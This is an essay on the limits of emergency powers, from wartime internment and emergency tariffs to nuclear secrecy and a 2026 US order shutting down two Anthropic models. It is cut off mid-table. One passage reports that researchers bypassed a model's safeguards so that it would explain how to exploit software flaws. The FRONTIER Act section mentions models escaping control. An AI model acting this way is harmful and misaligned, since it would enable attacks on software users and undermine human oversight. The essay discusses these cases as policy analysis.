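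The judges had relied on incomplete evidence. A federal court cancelled Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers discovered that officials had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the army's claims. In 2018 the Supreme Court said that its 1944 decision upholding the conviction had been gravely wrong from the start. Both corrections came decades after the people held in the camps had been released.

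The Supreme Court was much bolder in 1952, when President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. It ruled against him within eight weeks, and he returned the mills at once. One difference was the position of Congress, since judges take less of a risk in opposing a president when the legislature is on their side. Congress had made it a crime to disobey the exclusion orders of the Second World War, but it had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize factories in labour disputes.

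### The Belmarsh ruling

After the attacks of September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the government to detain foreigners without trial if it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. The government derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights to permit this. It held several of the detainees in Belmarsh prison in London.

In December 2004 the country's highest court, then a committee of the House of Lords, ruled for the detainees by eight votes to one. Most of the judges accepted the government's view that there was an emergency, but they found the response disproportionate and discriminatory. British citizens could be just as dangerous, yet the government did not detain them. The foreign suspects were also free to leave for any country that would take them, which made little sense if they were too dangerous to release.

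The ruling could not free anyone, because British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the detention power with "control orders", which could impose curfews and electronic tags. These restrictions were milder than prison, but they could apply to many more people because they covered citizens as well as foreigners. The ruling therefore led Parliament to end this form of detention and the discrimination in it, but only after some men had spent more than three years in prison without trial.

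### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government and sheltering "anti-state forces". The army's first decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Police closed the Assembly's gates and soldiers entered the building.

South Korea's constitution says that the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly, 151 of 300, demand it. Some members climbed over the fence to get in, while citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from President Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it around 4.30 a.m.

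The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. In February 2026 a trial court in Seoul sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

This is among the clearest recent successes of a constitutional limit on emergency power, but a narrow one. The vote would have failed if the police and soldiers had kept out another 40 members. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

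### Why American emergencies rarely end

The United States had 41 national emergencies in force in June 2023, the oldest of them 43 years old, according to *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023). A later newsletter article, The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, puts the total at 48. The first emergency listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) was declared in November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the president renewed the emergency again in November 2025.

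The country is less lawless than the total suggests, because most of these emergencies support economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president freeze foreign assets and block foreign transactions. Elizabeth Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* says presidents have long used IEEPA as a routine tool of foreign policy, largely with Congress's consent. But declaring any national emergency gives the president access to powers under 137 statutory provisions, some of which allow the president to take over communications facilities or control domestic transport.

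Congress can vote to end an emergency, but a president who wants to keep it can veto the resolution. In February 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both houses voted within a month to end it, and Trump vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 in favor of overriding him, which fell 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. In 2023 Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency, with a resolution that President Joe Biden opposed but signed.

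Canaparo and Larkin, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, think the veto is only part of the problem. For more than forty years, Congress also ignored the reviews that the National Emergencies Act requires every six months. Oversight takes a lot of work and wins few votes, and members usually object to emergencies only when the president belongs to the other party. The majority can also change its own procedures. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count towards the deadline for a vote on ending the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs.

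Goitein, who works at the liberal Brennan Center, argues that until 2019 the system depended mainly on presidents' restraint. Apart from those involving the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, presidents had declared only five emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, all after sudden events such as the September 2001 attacks or Hurricane Katrina. Biden later tried to use the COVID-19 emergency to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. In the first eight months of his second term, Trump declared nine emergencies, compared with Biden's 11 in four years. In Goitein's view, almost all of them were meant to bypass Congress.

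Canaparo and Larkin would repeal every emergency power that Congress could replace by legislating quickly, and end all others after two years at most. They cite the Militia Act of 1792 as an early law with stricter conditions. The president could call out state militias against an insurrection only after a judge certified that the ordinary authorities could not cope, and the law expired after two years. George Washington met its conditions before he suppressed the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794.

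A short deadline can end an emergency power even when Congress does not vote. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. He threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control, though Goitein points out that none of the 137 provisions available in a national emergency would have allowed this. Congress did not extend the period, and control returned to the city in September, although National Guard troops stayed under other laws.

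### The ruling on emergency tariffs

No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs before 2025. That February, Trump declared that illegal drugs had caused a public health crisis and imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another emergency over trade deficits, which he said had hollowed out American manufacturing, and imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on almost every trading partner. Within about a week, he raised the new rate for China from 34 to 84 and then to 125 per cent.

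Small businesses and twelve states sued over the tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority found no other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, which has normally set explicit limits when delegating it to presidents.

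Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports, and that Congress often gives presidents broad discretion in foreign affairs. A government facing a new danger will often need a broadly worded law, so a court that reads such laws narrowly may block a useful response. But tariffs over trade deficits are a poor example of this, because the deficits had existed for decades and Congress had plenty of time to vote.

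The ruling limits what a president may do after declaring an emergency. It did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency, a question the government said no court could review. Three of the six justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also wrote that a president needs clear permission from Congress for such extraordinary powers, even under an emergency statute. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case, so this broader principle is not binding.

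The protection also came late, because lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in place during the appeals. By the time the justices ruled, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*, and the justices gave no guidance on refunds.

Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs and announced new ones under a 1974 trade law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) casts doubt on whether this law covers trade deficits, and the government's lawyers had earlier said that it did not obviously apply to them. The Supreme Court's ruling did not stop the president from imposing tariffs, but it led him to use a law that caps them at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days.

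### Text, willingness and speed

| Measure | Who reviewed it | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German budget decrees, 1930 | Reichstag | 2 days | Cancelled, then replaced by new decrees |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Supreme Court | Over 2½ years | Upheld |
| Seizure of steel mills, 1952 | Supreme Court | 8 weeks | Ended at once |
| British detention of foreign suspects, 2001 | House of Lords | 3 years | Replaced by milder restrictions |
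| Border wall emergency, 2019 | Congress | 4 weeks | Continued after a veto |
| South Korean martial law, 2024 | National Assembly | 2½ hours | Ended within hours |
| American emergency tariffs, 2025 | Supreme Court | 1 year | Ended, partly replaced |

The Reichstag acted within two days and Congress within a month, but both lost, so speed alone was not enough. In South Korea, however, speed was essential, because a day's delay might have given the army time to arrest the Assembly's leaders. The courts' late rulings in the detention and tariff cases still had some effect, but they could not give people back the time they had lost, and recovering lost money would require further litigation. A late ruling is therefore a better safeguard against a bad tariff than against a wrongful detention, and it offers no protection if the government closes the courts.

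The wording of the constitution mattered most when the president and the legislature disagreed. A legislative majority could end an emergency measure in both Weimar Germany and South Korea, but only the German president could dissolve the legislature and reissue the measure. An American president can veto the legislature's decision to end an emergency. Clear wording also helps people outside the legislature. South Korean soldiers and officials could see, without judging whether the emergency was real, that President Yoon had to obey the vote.

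These rules worked only when people were willing to use them. The Reichstag kept its power to cancel decrees after 1930 but stopped using it, and Congress skipped its six-monthly reviews, which no president could veto. A good rule depends on fewer people showing courage. South Korea's rule needed 151 legislators to act, while the time limit on federal control of Washington's police needed none, because that control ended unless Congress extended it. These few famous cases are not a representative sample, but the COVID-19 record supports the same conclusion. *Governments and parliaments in a state of emergency*, which compares six parliamentary democracies, suggests that the balance of power before the pandemic partly explains how far executives dominated during it.

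A catastrophe could also prevent a willing legislature from meeting. An engineered virus might make it dangerous for members to gather, and a government could use the risk of meeting as an excuse not to convene them, as Serbia's did. Legislatures can prepare by arranging secure remote voting before an emergency and by denying the executive any power to suspend it.

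## What happens when the danger lasts for decades?

Time limits on emergency powers are based on the assumption that the crisis will end. People can see when an epidemic or a war is over, but no government can erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb. A power meant to contain a dangerous technology therefore has no natural end date. Either it becomes part of ordinary government, or legislators have to keep renewing it for as long as the knowledge exists. The United States has faced this problem with nuclear weapons since 1945.

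### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, while diplomats were discussing the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of atomic energy that later failed. The Act was an ordinary statute with no expiry date. It transferred the bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all the fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could produce it.

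The Act also created a new kind of secret called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data are secret from the moment they exist, so lawyers later called them "born secret". On the government's reading, this applies even to a weapon design worked out from published textbooks by a physicist who has never seen a government document.

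Congress kept some control through a joint committee, which the Commission had to keep fully informed. Congress also relaxed the state monopoly over time, letting private companies run reactors under licence in 1954 and own nuclear fuel in 1964. In 1974 it separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, because the Commission had been doing both. But it left the secrecy rule for weapons largely intact.

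### The Progressive case

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had read public sources, visited factories and interviewed people, but had no access to classified documents. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a federal court to block publication.

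Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article in March. American courts almost never forbid publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because Congress had expressly authorised injunctions to protect restricted data, and because of the possible consequences of a mistake. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. But wrongly allowing it, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly stopping it would infringe the freedom of the press. He considered the first outcome so much worse that even a small chance of it justified an injunction.

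The government dropped the case six months later, in September, the day after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out much of the same material. A researcher had already found reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. The magazine went on to publish the article, and no appeals court ever decided whether Congress may make an idea secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

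The court order delayed one magazine but could not stop other people from reaching the same conclusions. Even so, nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article. Guarding plutonium probably did far more to prevent that than guarding the ideas. If so, the nuclear precedent is weak support for secrecy in a field with no equivalent of plutonium.

### How one person came to control the weapons

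The American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, though no statute expressly says so. The practice began as a restraint on the army, whose orders in the summer of 1945 allowed it to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman stopped this and required his approval before another bomb was dropped. In 1948 he refused to let the armed forces keep the weapons, because he did not want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

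Long-range missiles later gave the rule a different purpose. A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and by the time officers had detected and assessed an attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to respond. So the procedure became very short. The president identifies himself with a code and gives an order, which the defence secretary cannot veto. Officers may refuse a plainly illegal order, but they would have little time to decide whether it was one.

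Control was never quite as concentrated as this suggests. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Under John F. Kennedy, the government began fitting weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use.

Defenders of sole authority argue that an enemy will be deterred only if it expects retaliation, and that an attack could destroy the government before Congress assembled. This is a good argument for letting one person answer an attack already under way, but even in that case missile submarines weaken it, because they would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. Acting quickly also risks responding to a false alarm. In November 1979 a training program on a warning computer made it appear that the Soviet Union had launched a full-scale attack, and officers had minutes to work out that it had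 not.

The argument from missile flight times hardly applies to using nuclear weapons first, since a president might have days to prepare. Bills introduced in Congress since 2016 would require a declaration of war before any first use, but none has passed. Supporters of the present rule reply that American allies rely on the threat of first use, and that an enemy might take the threat less seriously if Congress had to vote. If they are right, requiring a vote would do real harm, but that is a foreign policy concern unrelated to flight times.

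### Democracy or guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in practice handed decisions about these weapons to a small group of experts and officials. He called this guardianship, after Plato's idea that the people best qualified to rule should do so. A democracy can take back a decision it has delegated, but Dahl feared that citizens had given up control over nuclear weapons altogether, because they knew too little to judge what was being done on their behalf.

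Dahl took the case for guardianship seriously, because most voters know very little about nuclear strategy. But he thought guardians would need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and specialists have no better claim to moral judgement than anyone else. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but not how many deaths a country should risk to protect an ally. Even the technical knowledge is uncertain, since nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens could study one difficult issue for perhaps a year and announce their conclusions. This might work for deciding whether to allow first use, but it would be too slow for deciding how to respond to a missile in flight.

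Elaine Scarry went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the American constitution, which requires Congress to declare war and then a large number of people to agree to fight it. She found the second requirement in the Second Amendment's right to bear arms, which she read as spreading military power across the population. A president with nuclear weapons can wage war without either Congress or a large army. Scarry concluded that the country must dismantle its nuclear weapons.

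Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, and the framers did intend presidents to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress. Congress has also paid for the weapons for eighty years, which is a kind of consent to having them, though not to any particular use. A country that disarmed alone might be at the mercy of a nuclear-armed rival, which a republican would also count as domination. But Scarry's observation about soldiers is hard to dismiss. A ruler who needs millions of people to fight has to persuade them, and nuclear weapons removed that check long before robot armies became a concern.

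### Secrecy that outlived its emergency

Secrecy over inventions much less dangerous than nuclear weapons has also lasted for decades. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. The Act, passed during the Korean War, let secrecy orders stand without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that Truman had declared in December 1950. The war ended in 1953, but nobody ended the emergency. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that this temporary provision had lasted for 27 years, until March 1979. It expired then only because the National Emergencies Act had cancelled the powers that came with old emergencies.

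For most of that time, between 4,000 and just over 6,000 orders were in force. To obtain an order, an agency head needed only to believe that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", and the Patent Office could not overrule that judgment. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. One order covered radar-absorbing tiles made for a military aircraft. The air force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying the scrap securely would have cost about $650,000, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975. The House Committee on Government Operations found it odd that the government's power to keep inventions secret, which had been limited in wartime, was now assumed to be permanent in peacetime.

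Cryptography, the science of codes, was among the fields affected. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It gave no reasons and no end date, and withdrew the order that June after a public outcry. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how a group of academics, joined by the general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then considered requiring researchers to submit their papers to the agency before publication. The group proposed a voluntary system instead. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and its reviewers and the authors settled both cases amicably.

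Davida, the only member to dissent, warned that a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that the voluntary system might fail to stop a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough.

### The NSA and AI-assisted cryptography

Something like that breakthrough came from AI in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

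The joint statement did not mention any pause in research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the NSA's request. It also reported that the agency was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant finding. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a government request, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed on 8 December that it had asked for a pause. *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (Democracy Now!, 2026) called the request a directive and noted that the agency's legal authority was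 unclear.

| Restriction | Legal basis | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons data, since 1946 | Public statute | Secret from the start | When the government declassifies the data |
| Secrecy orders on inventions, 1951–1979 | Public statute | A defence agency | When the agency withdraws the order or the emergency ends |
| Review of cryptography papers, early 1980s | None, voluntary | The author | When the author chooses to publish |
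| Reported pause in AI cryptography research, 2026 | Unclear | The companies, at the NSA's request | No announced date |

The Atomic Energy Act is harsh, but anyone can read it, and *The Progressive* could fight it in court. A judge has much less to review when the government makes an informal request, and it is unclear how freely a company can refuse. VandeHei wrote that the administration had already rejected or pulled back several AI models, and likened this scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government's response to the encryption problem was smart. On Pettit's account, officials dominate a company if they can block its next product, even if they never do.

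There are good reasons for some secrecy. A published attack cannot be withdrawn, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Giving the government that decision is guardianship in Dahl's sense, and it may be reasonable for a few weeks.

The main objection to restricting AI encryption research is that finding weaknesses also lets people repair them. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that the NSA has a poor record of protecting encryption. It secretly influenced a public standard for generating encryption keys to weaken it, and the standards agency withdrew the algorithm after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Because the NSA's work includes breaking codes, it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. Foreign laboratories also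 remain free to continue the research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

If those estimates are right, secrecy can only delay the danger, and defenders need to use that time. Unlike the secret of the hydrogen bomb, knowledge of a weakness in old encryption loses most of its value once everyone has replaced that encryption, although spies could still decode messages they had already collected. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. A restriction tied to such a schedule would be much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

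### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs offered a general explanation of why temporary powers persist. Government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would have been without the crisis, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Agencies and the firms they pay want their work to continue, courts have approved new powers in rulings that later officials can cite, and the public has become used to the powers. Higgs thought the growth in government's powers mattered more than the growth in its spending.

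In the United States, emergency powers granted for a war have outlasted it. In 1917 Congress gave the president wartime control over foreign financial transactions. Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close the banks in 1933, in peacetime, and within days Congress approved his action and extended the law to any national emergency. In 1977 Congress passed a narrower version for peacetime, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which President Trump later invoked to impose tariffs.

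The evidence from spending is less clear. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, but fell back to about 11 per cent by 1948. Karen Rasler and William Thompson found in 1985 that global wars had permanently raised spending in major powers, while smaller wars generally had not. Governments have also grown for reasons unrelated to crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars but still ended up with a larger state relative to its economy than the United States.

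Some powers do disappear. Wartime rationing ended, and many American states cut back their governors' powers after COVID-19. The ratchet is a tendency, and it seems strongest for powers that few voters notice, such as secrecy orders, and weaker for powers like rationing, which people complained about every week.

### Eighty-one renewals

Suppose a legislature has to renew a power every 90 days for 20 years, which means about 81 votes. If each renewal carries an independent 2 per cent chance of serious abuse, the chance of at least one serious abuse over the whole period is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.98^81). Better oversight that halved the risk at each renewal would only reduce that chance to about 56 per cent. To keep it below 10 per cent, the risk per renewal would have to be no more than about one in 770.

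The 2 per cent is invented, and the total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the risks at each renewal are independent. The figure may instead represent a one-in-fifty chance that the country's institutions were too weak from the start. In that case, a country that passed the first few renewals safely would probably pass the rest, and the total risk would stay close to 2 per cent. But legislators are likely to read the evidence less carefully at the sixtieth vote than at the first, which would increase the risk.

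The calculation also does not show that renewing less often is safer. Yearly renewals at 2 per cent each lower the total to 33 per cent, but only if the vote itself creates the risk. If abuse comes from officials' daily use of the power, fewer votes mean fewer chances to catch it. The risk of catastrophe also accumulates, from 1 per cent in a single year to 18 per cent over 20 years, so a country that gives up the power takes a risk every year too.

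### Permanent law, sunset clauses and triggers

One alternative is to regulate a lasting danger under permanent law instead of emergency powers. Nuclear power has operated under licences since 1954, with published rules, inspections and a right to challenge decisions in court. Officials working under such a law don't need to prolong a crisis to keep their powers. This approach suits narrow controls over materials and equipment, such as DNA screening. It is much less suitable for detention without trial or reading everyone's messages, because a permanent law stays in force unless its opponents get it repealed.

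A sunset clause requires those who want to keep a power to win a new vote, but legislators often renew such powers out of habit. Britain passed a "temporary" terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, then renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. The American Patriot Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two became the basis for collecting the phone records of most Americans. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, when the provision was again about to expire, and let the provision lapse in 2020.

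The situation had changed by 2015 because Snowden had told the public what the government was doing with the power. A sunset clause therefore works better if the law also requires an independent body to report, before each vote, how often officials have used the power, what it has achieved, whom it has harmed, and whether something milder would now be enough. Without the report, the power would lapse. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, so the reviewers would need access that the agency could not refuse. Legislators could add Ackerman's escalator for the harshest powers, if they accept that a small minority may eventually end a protection that is still needed.

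The third option is an automatic trigger, a measurable condition that starts or ends a power without a vote. For example, a ban on publishing an encryption weakness could end once hospitals, banks and power grids had moved to the new standards, or on a fixed date if they hadn't finished by then. Whoever measures the condition has a good deal of power. An agency that liked the ban might be slow to certify that the work was complete, so an outside auditor would help.

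Using a trigger to start a power is riskier than using one to end it. If a trigger ends a secrecy rule too early, defenders lose some time. But in November 1979, a training program caused a false warning of a missile attack, which could have started a nuclear war if missiles had been set to launch automatically on a warning. This difference in risk also matters for proposals to shut down dangerous AI systems.

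## What powers do governments have, or seek, to stop a dangerous AI system?

Shutting down an AI system by mistake would cut off everyone who relies on it, though it would do far less harm than launching missiles by mistake. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The government had to use an export law because Congress had never given any official a specific power to stop a dangerous AI model. Members of both parties have since proposed such a power.

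### The order of 12 June 2026

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people from hacking with it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed those safeguards, after which Fable 5 would identify vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. An American company then took its concerns about the bypass to senior officials, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

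Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, responded with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This one covered every foreign person, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented.

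Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and a wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so it disabled the models for everyone. An order can therefore affect many more people than it covers if a company can't tell who is covered. This order may also have made the flaw harder to fix, because it barred some of Anthropic's own staff from using the models.

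On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored that model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 30 June, when Commerce ended the whole order after 18 days, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

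It is hard to say whether the order was necessary. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models had them too. Some observers suspected the government of singling the company out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Commerce did not publish the letter or its reasons when it acted, so outsiders could not check either account. The withdrawal doesn't settle the question, because the order may have been unnecessary or may have already achieved its purpose.

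### Did the government have the legal power?

American lawyers usually approach questions of presidential power through *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised their actions and the least when they act against its will. Where Congress has been silent, they are in a "zone of twilight", and their power depends largely on the circumstances.

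The US Commerce Department claimed to have authority from Congress. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Neither the 2018 Act nor the military intelligence rule fits the order well. The Act mentions telling a particular person that a licence is required, but only for technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment. If Commerce skipped that process, its claim is much weaker. The military intelligence rule concerns a few countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

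More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays on its servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. As Mayer Brown points out, a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export law to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

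If Commerce had forbidden Anthropic to send the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad, it would probably have had Congress's authority. Its control of remote use belongs at best in Jackson's zone of twilight, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. A bill that has not passed is poor evidence that Congress opposed the power, whereas by 1952 Congress had rejected a power to seize factories. The government could also argue that a working attack program written by Fable 5 for a foreign user is controlled technology. That would justify requiring a licence for such programs, but hardly for recipes or legal letters.

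In 2026 the Supreme Court refused to stretch an emergency statute to cover tariffs, which suggests that judges might refuse to stretch export law too. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so the company must show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. The courts may never decide whether the order was lawful, because they tend to dismiss such cases once the government withdraws an order, unless it seems likely to issue another. The *Progressive* case ended in much the same way in 1979, leaving the legal question open.

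Other statutes would not have helped the government much more. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped President Trump from banning the video app TikTok. The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly lets the government direct production. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, a much milder step than shutting a model down. The Communications Act lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but it is unclear whether a court would count a data centre as one.

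Officials can also ask developers to limit a release. On the day Lutnick relaxed the rule on Mythos 5, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules, asserted that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". When requests are informal, the public cannot see whether officials treat rival companies alike.

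### Due process and free speech

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means telling the owner about the case and listening to a reply. National security does not remove this duty. After the president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a naval base, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

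When a danger is urgent, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous surface mine at once, because the operator could get a prompt hearing and then go to court. An immediate order against Fable 5 could have been constitutional with similar safeguards, but export rules, which allow an appeal within the Commerce Department, set no firm deadline for deciding it. The government could reply that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners. That is a good argument about Anthropic's sales abroad but a weaker one about its American customers, whom the company also had to cut off.

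Free speech is a less certain ground for challenging the order. American courts have treated computer code as speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. A judge could therefore see the order as a control on a hacking tool, which is easier to defend than a ban on an article like Howard Morland's. The government would normally still have to show that the order did not restrict much more speech than necessary. That would be difficult, because the order stopped people from asking Fable 5 about poetry on the grounds that others might use it to break into computers. Foreigners abroad cannot usually invoke the First Amendment, but foreigners living in the United States can, and Americans have a right to receive information from overseas.

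The exemption for trusted partners weakens the government's case on both points. If Commerce could write a narrower order on 26 June, a court would ask why it had not done so on 12 June. Urgency might explain only the first day or two of the delay. The order's focus on foreigners also resembles the flaw the House of Lords found in the Belmarsh detentions, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Export law is designed to deal with foreigners, so this mainly suggests that the government was using the wrong law.

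### The FRONTIER Act

Charlie Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government had been caught by surprise and had improvised the June order with legally doubtful powers, giving the company no due process. He took no firm position on whether the order was wise, but he wanted Congress to pass a law designed for such situations.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A bad train crash can injure that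 many people, so the threshold is far below the level of harm that would overwhelm ordinary institutions. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. After the order was issued, the company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings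 on the current facts.

| | Order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
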